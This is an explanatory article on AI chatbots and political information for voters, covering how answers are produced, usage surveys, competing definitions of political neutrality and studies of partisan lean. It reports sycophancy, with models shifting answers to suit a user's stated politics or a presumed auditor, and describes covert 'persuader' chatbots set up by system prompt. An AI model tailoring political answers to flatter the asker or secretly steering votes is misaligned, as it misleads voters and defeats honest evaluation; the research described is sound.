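# AI Explanation of Political Issues: Partisan and Nonpartisan Chatbots and Their Effects on Voters

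## How do voters get political explanations from AI?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in conversation. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. People use chatbots for recipes and computer code, and increasingly for politics. They ask chatbots to explain a tariff, compare two candidates, check a claim they heard, or tell them whom to vote for.

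Some chatbots aim to be nonpartisan, which usually means presenting each side's case without choosing one. Partisan chatbots argue for one party, candidate or ideology, either openly or without telling the user. Both kinds could change what voters know, what they believe and how they feel about their political opponents, and researchers now run experiments to measure how much.

In September 2026, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours on his porch going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT (NPR, *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). Midterms are the national elections held halfway through a US president's term. Johnson had the chatbot list every race, told it that he usually votes Republican but not for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement, and then compared the Senate candidates issue by issue. On immigration, ChatGPT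 summarised the record of the sitting Republican senator. It had found little about her opponent's position and declined to fill the gap with standard Democratic positions.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Besides the user's question, an answer like that one can depend on the training text, later training, the operator's instructions, web search and memory.

Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next word (strictly, the next "token", a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. The trained model can assign a probability to every possible next word in any text. To write an answer, it picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. At this stage it looks nothing up. It relies on what it learned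 in training, which is spread across those numbers, so it tends to be more reliable on a famous senator than on a county judge few people have written about. Because chance affects which words it picks, it rarely answers the same question in the same wording twice. The training text also ends at some date. Anthropic explains that Claude has such a "knowledge cutoff", so without further help it will have no information about a candidate who entered the race after that date.

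After this process, a model only continues text, so it might follow a question with five more questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts, until it is likely to give the kind of answer the raters prefer. A company can use this stage, called post-training, to determine much of how a chatbot handles politics, including whether it volunteers opinions, how it describes a contested policy, and whether it declines to recommend candidates.

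The system prompt comes next. It is a set of standing instructions from the operator that the model reads before the user's message, and users normally don't see it. Anyone who can write a paragraph can write a system prompt, whereas post-training takes expertise and computing power, so the system prompt is the easiest place to turn a neutral assistant into a partisan one. System prompts also complicate research, because many studies query models through an API, a channel meant for software, where the model may lack the instructions and tools of the consumer app. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University, criticizes API tests because they can miss what a voter sees on a phone.

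Web search lets a chatbot answer questions about events after its training cutoff. The program sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the text the model reads before answering. Search does not always start automatically, so Anthropic tested whether it did on more than 600 questions about the midterms. When a search does run, the answer depends a good deal on the results. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, counted 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 election answers from seven AI products, or about ten per answer. OpenAI controls the source more closely for registration deadlines and polling places, where ChatGPT uses data that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

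Memory is the most recent addition. ChatGPT summarizes a user's earlier conversations and uses the summaries in later ones, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Someone who once mentioned a job at an oil refinery may get an answer on energy policy that takes the job into account. Even with memory off, the model often still has access to the user's full name and rough location, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project.

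The voter's question can also carry as much political information as all the rest. The blog post *Use AI This Election* gives a sample prompt for the June 2026 California primary in which the voter names a political label and three favourite writers, then asks for biographies, policies, endorsements and advice on each race. An answer to that prompt will lean toward the voter's stated politics because the prompt asks for advice on that basis.

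Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these layers produced a given sentence. Johnson remembered that ChatGPT had once refused to discuss politics, but by September it was offering to compare candidates by criteria he chose. OpenAI may have changed the post-training or the system prompt, or Johnson may have worded his question differently. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, which makes any bias difficult to trace.

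### Four kinds of tool

The same language model can serve quite different purposes, and much confusion about "political AI" comes from treating them as one.

Johnson used a general assistant, which answers political questions but also helps with tasks such as meal plans and job applications. Nearly all current use of AI for political explanations involves this kind of product. Their makers did not design these assistants mainly for elections, but have added election safeguards.

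A purpose-built voter guide does one job, from a fixed body of material. Researchers at Stanford University built one on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American elections, and describe it in *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. They tested it during the 2024 campaign with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, and those who used it rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. (Those are users' impressions. A voter who needs a guide to a school board race is poorly placed to notice its mistakes.)

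An openly partisan assistant argues from a declared position, much as a party newspaper does. Users know which side it is on, so they can discount what it writes or seek it out because of its position.

A persuader chatbot is run for a cause and is meant to change people's votes or beliefs. A campaign, lobby or foreign government might operate one, and might not tell users its purpose. Most experiments on AI persuasion study this kind of chatbot, which researchers create by giving an ordinary model a system prompt to win people over to a candidate or policy. Their results therefore show what a chatbot can do when it is instructed to persuade, not how ChatGPT affects Johnson.

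A general assistant can give partisan advice when the user supplies the partisan goal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a self-described liberal Democrat in Los Angeles asked Claude for progressive sources and strategic options in the mayoral primary, hoping to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman.

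### How many people use AI for politics

Estimates of the share of US adults who used AI for political information in 2026 range from 8% to 40%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the low figure, from a survey of 5,273 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, between 12 and 18 October. The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, two American civic organisations. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares the two estimates and attributes the gap to how the question is asked.

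That is plausible, because small changes in wording change these numbers a lot. Pew asked whether people *are using* chatbots for information about *the 2026 elections*, which excludes a question someone asked a chatbot about tariffs last year and anything the respondent thinks of as news or general knowledge. In *Views on AI in elections* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults in April 2026 about using chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 56% said they never did, so up to 44% do at least occasionally. How occasional users are counted matters just as much. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, the 2025 baseline, 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely, so a headline could accurately report either 9% or 25%.

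The 8% is best read as the share of people who had deliberately asked a chatbot about this election by mid-October, roughly 20 million people. It probably missed some who asked in the last two weeks before the election. The 40% more loosely measures contact with AI on electoral matters, and neither figure measures AI's influence on voters.

Many more US adults use chatbots than use them for election information, so the number who do both could grow. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found in February that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024 on a slightly different question, and that 42% use them to search for information. In the October survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and over.

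Many more people see AI-written text without opening a chatbot. Search engines such as Google and Bing now often show an AI summary above their links. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults came across these summaries at least sometimes in August 2026, and 59% did so often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Eddy cautions that part of the increase may be people noticing the summaries more. In the February survey, 60% said they read them. None of these questions was specifically about political searches, but a person who types a candidate's name into Google may well get a political explanation from AI and remember it as looking something up.

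### What people ask

Mostly they ask for information. Pew's October survey put the question to the 427 respondents who used chatbots for the election, and a news report on it, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), gives the breakdown:

| Purpose | Share of election-information users |
|---|---|
| Candidates' positions on issues | 76% |
| Checking claims heard or read elsewhere | 71% |
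| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% |
| Suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for | 40% |
| Registration, polling places, voting by mail | 40% |

With so few respondents, the margin of error is plus or minus 5.7 percentage points. Forty per cent of 8% is about 3% of all adults.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, analysed 250,000 conversations from a single recent week. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day, 3 November, about 10% of US conversations were political and more than 5% concerned elections, about ten times the earlier share. Most people still wanted facts, such as how to register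 or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding when the question was about judicial races or ballot measures, where voters decide directly on a proposed law.

The exception makes sense because ballot measures and many judicial races have no party labels, and local news may not have covered them. A chatbot's answer could also have the most influence here, since a voter with no prior opinion has nothing to compare it with.

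Pew and Anthropic measured requests for voting advice differently. Two in five of Pew's election users wanted suggestions on how to choose, while only about one in fifty election conversations in Anthropic's October sample asked for a choice. Pew counted people who had sought suggestions at least once and Anthropic counted conversations, so a voter who asked ten factual questions and then one for advice would raise Pew's figure far more than Anthropic's. Pew's wording is also broader, since advice on *how to choose* need not name a candidate.

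These findings also cover only one company's users, and the company did the classifying. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of US adults used Claude in February, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis, likewise found that people sought information more than recommendations, but it used Anthropic's data, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT's much larger group of users behaves the same way.

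### How researchers measure an effect on voters

Surveys of chatbot use cannot show how chatbots affect political opinions. People who ask chatbots about elections are younger than those who do not, and they probably differ in other ways that nobody has recorded. If they also vote differently, chatbots may not be the cause.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who talks to the chatbot. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 voters and ask each to rate a candidate from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns half of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for the candidate. The other half, the control group, chat about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the candidate again. Because the groups were formed by chance, they should have been alike on average in age, party and everything else before the conversations. If their final average ratings differ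 by more than chance would normally produce, the difference is attributed to the conversation. Careful teams also preregister the study by publishing their analysis plan beforehand, so that they cannot search the data for a flattering result.

Researchers report the size of an effect in three units, which are easy to confuse.

If the chatbot group ends with an average candidate rating of 53 and the control group with 50, the effect is three points on the rating scale. Everyone's rating may have risen slightly, or one person in ten may have raised theirs by thirty points. The effect doesn't necessarily mean many votes changed, because someone who moves from 20 to 23 still dislikes the candidate.

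If 43% of the chatbot group intend to vote for the candidate, against 40% of the control group, the difference is three *percentage points*, or 30 more supporters in every 1,000 people. This would be a very large effect in a close race, but it is harder to detect than a three-point difference in ratings. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone can easily shift the difference in vote share by about four percentage points either way. For the difference in average ratings, the shift is under three points if the ratings vary as widely as such ratings often do. This is one reason experiments often report ratings even though votes decide elections.

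The third unit, the *standard deviation (SD)*, lets researchers compare results from different scales. It measures how far people's answers typically fall from the average. If ratings of a candidate have an SD of 30 points, a three-point shift is an effect of 0.1 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 54% of it. If the ratings had been closer together at the start, with an SD of 10, the same shift would be 0.3 SD.

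The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same election questions in the last days before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two other AI models then rated the political slant of every answer on a seven-point scale, from −3 for the Democratic side to +3 for the Republican. In the preliminary results, switching memory on or off changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than asking again did, or about a tenth of a point on the scale. The study did not measure whether the users changed their minds.

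## What would make a political answer balanced?

Rating an answer's slant, as two AI models did in the Princeton study, requires some idea of what an unslanted answer looks like. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and an answer can meet one but not another.

One question is enough to compare them: should the government impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights? (The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to keep and bear arms.) Two of the research teams below asked Americans this question.

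### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no answer to such a question can be fully neutral. A middle position such as "some new restrictions but no bans" is still a political position, and people on both sides reject it. Saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even giving both sides a respectful hearing rests on values such as tolerance and civility. No one could confirm that an answer was neutral either, because its political effects are uncertain and the developer's true intentions are hidden.

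Chatbots also face technical obstacles to balance. People with political views wrote the text a model learns from and rated its answers during training. Chance also affects the wording of each answer, so a model that is neutral on average can still favor one side in the one answer a voter reads.

Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways developers could approximate it, each with a drawback. These include refusing to answer, labelling a biased answer as biased, and offering users many chatbots with different leanings. They show that no answer is neutral by every standard at once. An answer might still meet one clearly stated standard, and they accept that some narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible for people who already agree on values like tolerance.

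### Refusing to answer

A chatbot that declines to discuss gun control favours neither side in words, and nobody can misread it, but the voter learns nothing. Fisher and colleagues point out that this can do harm, for instance when members of a minority group cannot find out what their rights are. Refusals can also add up to a bias, as when a chatbot writes the case for stricter gun laws but declines to write the case against them.

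Instead of refusing to answer, some chatbots give a related fact, such as the date of the Second Amendment. This is more useful than a refusal, but users may take the fact as a hint about what to think. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. If the chatbot replies with the current share, the user may think it endorses that share.

### No slant that readers notice

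Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford measured balance by having more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, as described in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). On the death penalty, an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition and left out victims' families and deterrence, and readers rated it left-leaning. A Google model's answer included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that the states disagree, and readers rated it neutral.

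By this standard, an answer on gun control is balanced if readers do not see it as favouring Democrats or Republicans. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that readers scored as unslanted.

An empty answer can also pass as balanced. "Gun policy is a complex issue that calls for careful thought" favours nobody, but it doesn't explain the issue. Harrison reports that models used words like "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often when the researchers instructed them to be neutral. Hall also told her that a neutral stance could reinforce the status quo, which is itself a slant.

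### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

A tester can instead ask the chatbot for two essays, one in favour of stricter gun laws and one in favour of broad gun rights. The chatbot is even-handed if it was equally willing to write both and they have the same depth and quality. Fisher and colleagues describe a related standard, "uniform neutrality", under which a chatbot treats similar requests alike regardless of who is asking or which political side the topic is associated with. For example, a chatbot that speaks warmly of Barack Obama should speak about as warmly of Donald Trump.

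This test suits developers, because they can write thousands of pairs and have another AI model score them. But two equally misleading essays would pass it. It also doesn't settle what answer a voter should get when they ask what to think about gun control, because that request has no mirror image.

### Coverage of the range of views

The "Overton window" is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues score an answer by how much of that range it represents. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, each of whom took three of 60 questions. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their view. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group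 counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it rate the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The answer's score is the share of viewpoints it covers.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on the gun control question. Suppose an answer represents only the view that stricter laws would reduce violence, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed view that accepts regulation but affirms the Second Amendment, which about 5% held. It scores 2/6, or 0.33. Their other version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many participants held it, which gives the same answer 0.66. The weighted score looks respectable even though the answer leaves out the views of a third of the participants, presumably including those who put gun rights first.

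The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models had covered it. An answer can present both of the usual sides and still score poorly on this measure. Fisher and colleagues found that GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, but GPT-4o also labelled the answers.

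Adding a viewpoint never lowers the coverage score, so a chatbot could score well by listing many views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with "validity", the share of the views in an answer that people actually support. An answer that gave all six real views on gun control and six invented ones would have a coverage of 1.0 and a validity of 0.5. Models also cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, so a voter who begins "as a gun owner" may get fewer views.

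A model can have good coverage and still be perceived as slanted. On 15 questions used by both Westwood's team and Poole-Dayan and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage of the models compared, but Westwood's raters judged it the second most slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage, and suggest that developers may have to trade one for the other. The evidence is weak because they compared only seven models, and with so few, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance about one time in three.

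### Rules written by experts

Newspapers have long used editorial standards to address this problem, and Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to chatbots in *NewsBench*. Their organisation, Forum AI, interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals and turned their answers into a flowchart. The flowchart starts with the type of request, because what counts as neutral depends on it. "Should we have stricter gun laws?" depends on values, so the chatbot should balance the sides. "Write a speech for stricter gun laws" is an instruction, which a neutral chatbot carries out faithfully. "Why does the government want to take everyone's guns?" contains a loaded premise, which the chatbot should correct without advocating for the other side.

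When specialists applied these rules separately, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wilde and colleagues then trained AI judges to copy the specialists and ran 3,135 prompts through four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the neutrality check 83.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 82.2%, ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) 74.8% and Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, 70.1%. The failures that leaned one way mostly leaned left, except for Grok's, which mostly leaned right.

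The companion paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), makes the case for experts over crowds. Ordinary readers cannot tell whether an analysis of a foreign crisis is sound, but people who have practised for years and learned from their mistakes often can. This argument works well for judging sources but less well for judging neutrality, because editors cannot learn from later events whether an article was biased. Goldfarb and colleagues note that expertise tends to be unreliable without such feedback, as in long-range political prediction.

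High agreement shows that the experts could follow the rules, but the rules could still be wrong. Wilde and colleagues concede that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the lines. They also keep the full flowcharts private, so a voter who distrusts the verdicts cannot check them.

### Maximum equal approval

Another approach is to ask both sides whether they approve. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed this in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) and compared it to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides.

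Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned the proposal into mathematics and tested it. Let x be a question and y a possible answer. Let s₁(x, y) be the approval the answer gets from one side, and s₂(x, y) the approval it gets from the other. The definition then has two steps:

1. Keep only the answers on the "Pareto frontier". An answer is on the frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other.
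2. Among those, choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

The result is the maximum equal approval answer. In theory, the frontier has exactly one point where both sides approve equally, because along the frontier one side's approval can rise only as the other's falls. This assumes that small edits can shift approval by small amounts, and that each side has some answers it likes better than the other side does.

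For the test, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion, deportation and school vouchers. They defined the two sides of each issue by a standard survey question. For gun control, they searched an archive of past polls and found three common wordings. They based their question on the wording in which people chose between a right to own guns and controls on ownership, which pollsters had used in 39 surveys since 1993. Defining the sides by position rather than by party matters because most participants, when asked about four issues, did not consistently take the liberal side or the conservative side.

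They then collected 200 questions, ten per issue, nearly all from posts on the discussion site Reddit. Some were neutral ("What are your opinions on gun control?"), and others were angry or leaned toward one side or the other. Each question got eight answers, for 1,600 in total. Five were default responses, one each from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama (Meta's model). GPT wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced response with a short paragraph for each side and an ending that chose neither. Each answer had a limit of about 150 words.

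The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The team released the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset named PARETO. The approval score runs from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with "agree" at 0.75. A score of 0.68 means the average rating was a little below "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

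| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
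| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |

Grok's default response has a gap of only 0.01 between average conservative and liberal approval, the same as the balanced response. But both groups approve of the balanced response more (0.68 against 0.60 among conservatives, and 0.69 against 0.61 among liberals), so Grok's response is eliminated at step 1, before gaps are compared. GPT's default response passes step 1 because liberals prefer it to the balanced response, but it loses at step 2 because its gap is 0.12.

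Stray and colleagues do this calculation separately for each issue, which shows a further problem with Grok. Its responses were more popular with the liberal side on abortion and affirmative action, and with the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy. These leans cancel out in the average, but a voter who asks about deportation still gets a response that conservatives like more than liberals do.

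The other four models' default responses got higher approval from liberals than from conservatives on average, but on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most default responses got higher approval from conservatives. Approval fell when the question was politically or emotionally charged.

The definition applies to a single answer, but only about 19 people in the study read each answer, too few to compare the two sides. The score for each issue therefore averages one type of answer over ten questions, with roughly 190 readers from both sides combined. Small gaps on a single issue could easily be chance, so the balanced response's wins on 12 of 20 issues are better evidence of how it does overall than of how it does on any particular issue.

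### What balance costs

People like an answer best when it argues for their own side. Approval of the balanced response was less than 10% lower, at 0.68 instead of 0.74 among conservatives and 0.69 instead of 0.75 among liberals. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all.

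Agreement that the response was *fair* fell by at most 2% on average. Many readers evidently enjoyed a balanced answer less but still thought it fair.

Stray and colleagues take the small loss as a sign that partisans might accept a balanced chatbot. The survey only partly supports that, because participants imagined an AI answering a stranger's question and were paid to read the answer. In daily use, people can drop a chatbot that keeps making the other side's case, but nobody in this study had that choice.

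### Values, facts and false balance

A useful explanation of gun control will probably address three questions, and only some of it should be even-handed. Whether to restrict guns depends partly on how a person weighs safety against liberty, and no evidence can settle that. Whether gun deaths rose last year is a matter of fact. Whether a particular ban would save lives is also a factual question, though the evidence may be mixed.

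False balance means treating two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives an example from February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide. Under Hall's rule, a chatbot should set out the competing views when values conflict or the evidence is mixed, and state plainly when the evidence is overwhelming.

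Someone then has to decide when the evidence is overwhelming, and even professionals find that difficult. When Wilde and colleagues asked fact-checking experts to judge whether individual claims were true, agreement was only 0.39, compared with 0.72 for neutrality. Most disputes were about how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and the experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most".

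Their results also show that neutrality and accuracy are separate qualities. ChatGPT came third of four on neutrality, but 91.1% of its answers contained no false claim. Claude came second on neutrality, and only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. (Claude's answers averaged 17 checkable claims, so one slip was enough to fail. About 4% of its claims were false, against under 1% of ChatGPT's, and the AI judge sometimes rejected claims that experts accepted.)

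Stray and colleagues kept to questions about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, and not whether the climate is changing. Readers strongly disliked the balanced response only 4% of the time, and about a tenth of those complaints were about false balance. One reader wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". But school vouchers are a policy dispute, and that reader was rejecting the other side's values as much as its evidence. The study therefore cannot show how a balanced response would do on a question with a known answer.

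### Is approval the right test?

Stray and colleagues accept that approval does not make an answer true. But they argue that most real controversies mix facts with values, and that many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. They also expect the method to favour accuracy, because people will mark down an answer that makes a misleading case for their opponents. They cite research in which partisan motives helped crowds check facts, but leave it to future work to test whether maximum equal approval has the same effect.

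Comparing answers by readers' approval penalises a falsehood only if readers recognise it as one. If most people on one side believe something false about gun deaths, an answer that corrects them will lose their approval, and a vaguer answer may win. Developers who used this test would need to check accuracy separately.

In *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, Jonathan Stray, who led the study, rejects defining a neutral chatbot as one that changes nobody's mind. Facts sometimes change minds, so a chatbot that had to avoid all influence would have to hide them or even lie. Stray and colleagues write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade.

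They choose approval because they think neutrality is meant to preserve trust. A mediator stays neutral so that both sides keep trusting the mediator, and they want the same for a source of information that everyone uses. Approval did correlate with agreeing that "I can trust this AI" and with willingness to use it again. However, participants answered all these questions in a row about the same text, so part of the correlation may arise simply because people who liked an answer ticked "agree" throughout.

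Critics of formal equality object that treating two sides alike preserves any advantage one already has. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, which often helps the weaker side. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. Another worry is that a balanced chatbot will spread terrible ideas by repeating them. Stray and colleagues answer that an idea with enough believers to create a public controversy is no longer fringe, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make exceptions for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

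A balanced answer also requires deciding who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have one of them. With room for two, a group would need at least half the population. Stray and colleagues used two sides on gun control, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on the same question. A participant who wanted both some regulation and a firm Second Amendment had to pick one of Stray's two sides before rating anything.

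## Do today's chatbots favour one side?

Most tests place today's chatbots somewhat left of centre in American politics. How far left they appear depends a good deal on how the tester asks the questions. A chatbot that leans neither way on average may still tilt its answers toward each user's side.

### Political quizzes

Researchers first measured chatbots' political lean by giving them quizzes written for people. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz, turns agreement or disagreement with 62 statements into a position on an economic and a social axis. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbot models 11 such quizzes, ten times each. His program added wording to each question that pressed the model to choose one of the allowed answers, and a second model matched the reply to one of those answers. If none matched, the program asked again, up to ten times.

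Most of the quizzes placed the average model left of centre. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the average scores were −3.7 on the economic axis (left) and −4.2 on the social axis (libertarian). However, the Nolan Test classed most of the same models as centrists, so the results depend partly on how the quiz is written.

The Political Compass also has a flaw that should push scores to the right. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 statements that express right-wing views and 20 that express left-wing ones. A model inclined to agree with everything would therefore score slightly right of centre, but the models still scored on the left.

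### Why a quiz score predicts real answers poorly

Few voters give a chatbot four options and require it to pick one. In Rozado's tests, GPT-4 failed to pick an allowed answer 33% of the time, mostly because it replied that it had no political preferences. A voter would have seen that reply, but the quiz score excludes it and counts the answer the model chose when the program asked again. Rozado (2025) accepts in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that forced choices do not reflect how people normally use chatbots.

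Quiz statements are also more abstract than most political decisions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda. An overall score can also hide strong views on the one issue a voter asks about. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compares 31 models with legislators, judges and US voters, and finds that the models' small average lean results from extreme positions that offset each other.

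The multiple-choice format can also make it obvious that a question is part of a test. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the prompt didn't describe the person asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when it presented the asker as a progressive Democrat.

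They attribute the shifts to *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user, and suspect that it also affects ordinary quiz scores. When they asked the models to describe who was asking an unlabelled question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a self-described progressive. Part of the left lean in quizzes may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to a presumed researcher, pollster or academic.

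The evidence for that explanation is suggestive but not firm. A model may treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and Törnberg and Schimmel concede that this probably accounts for some of the shift. The models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right, which they take as a sign of sycophancy. But they tested only six models, and they calculated each model's shift from the same starting score that measured its lean, which makes some correlation likely anyway.

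### What readers notice

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided forced choices by having people read full answers, as in the death penalty example earlier. Readers compared pairs of anonymised answers, making 180,126 evaluations according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw a left lean in nearly every model's answers. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Readers perceived four times as much lean in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they could not reliably tell from neutral.

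The most persuasive part of this evidence is that Republicans and Democrats both saw a left lean. If only Republicans had seen one, they might have been objecting to views they disliked. It is harder to explain why Democrats would see a left lean that wasn't there.

Readers can still miss a slant when an answer leaves out a fact they may not know. They also rate answers to someone else's questions, so the method cannot detect whether a chatbot's answers change with the user. The results go out of date quickly because companies have since replaced the models Hall's team tested, and Hall told Harrison that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly.

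Tests of newer models mostly suggest a left lean too. In the study by Stray and colleagues, liberals approved of most default responses more than conservatives did. When The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides 93% of the time.

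### Testing the model and testing the product

In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. It told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. GPT also picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

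OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the API, which is meant for software, and that the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* recounts a similar complaint that Meta made in 2024 about a test of its Llama 2 model. This argument serves the companies' interests, but there is evidence for it.

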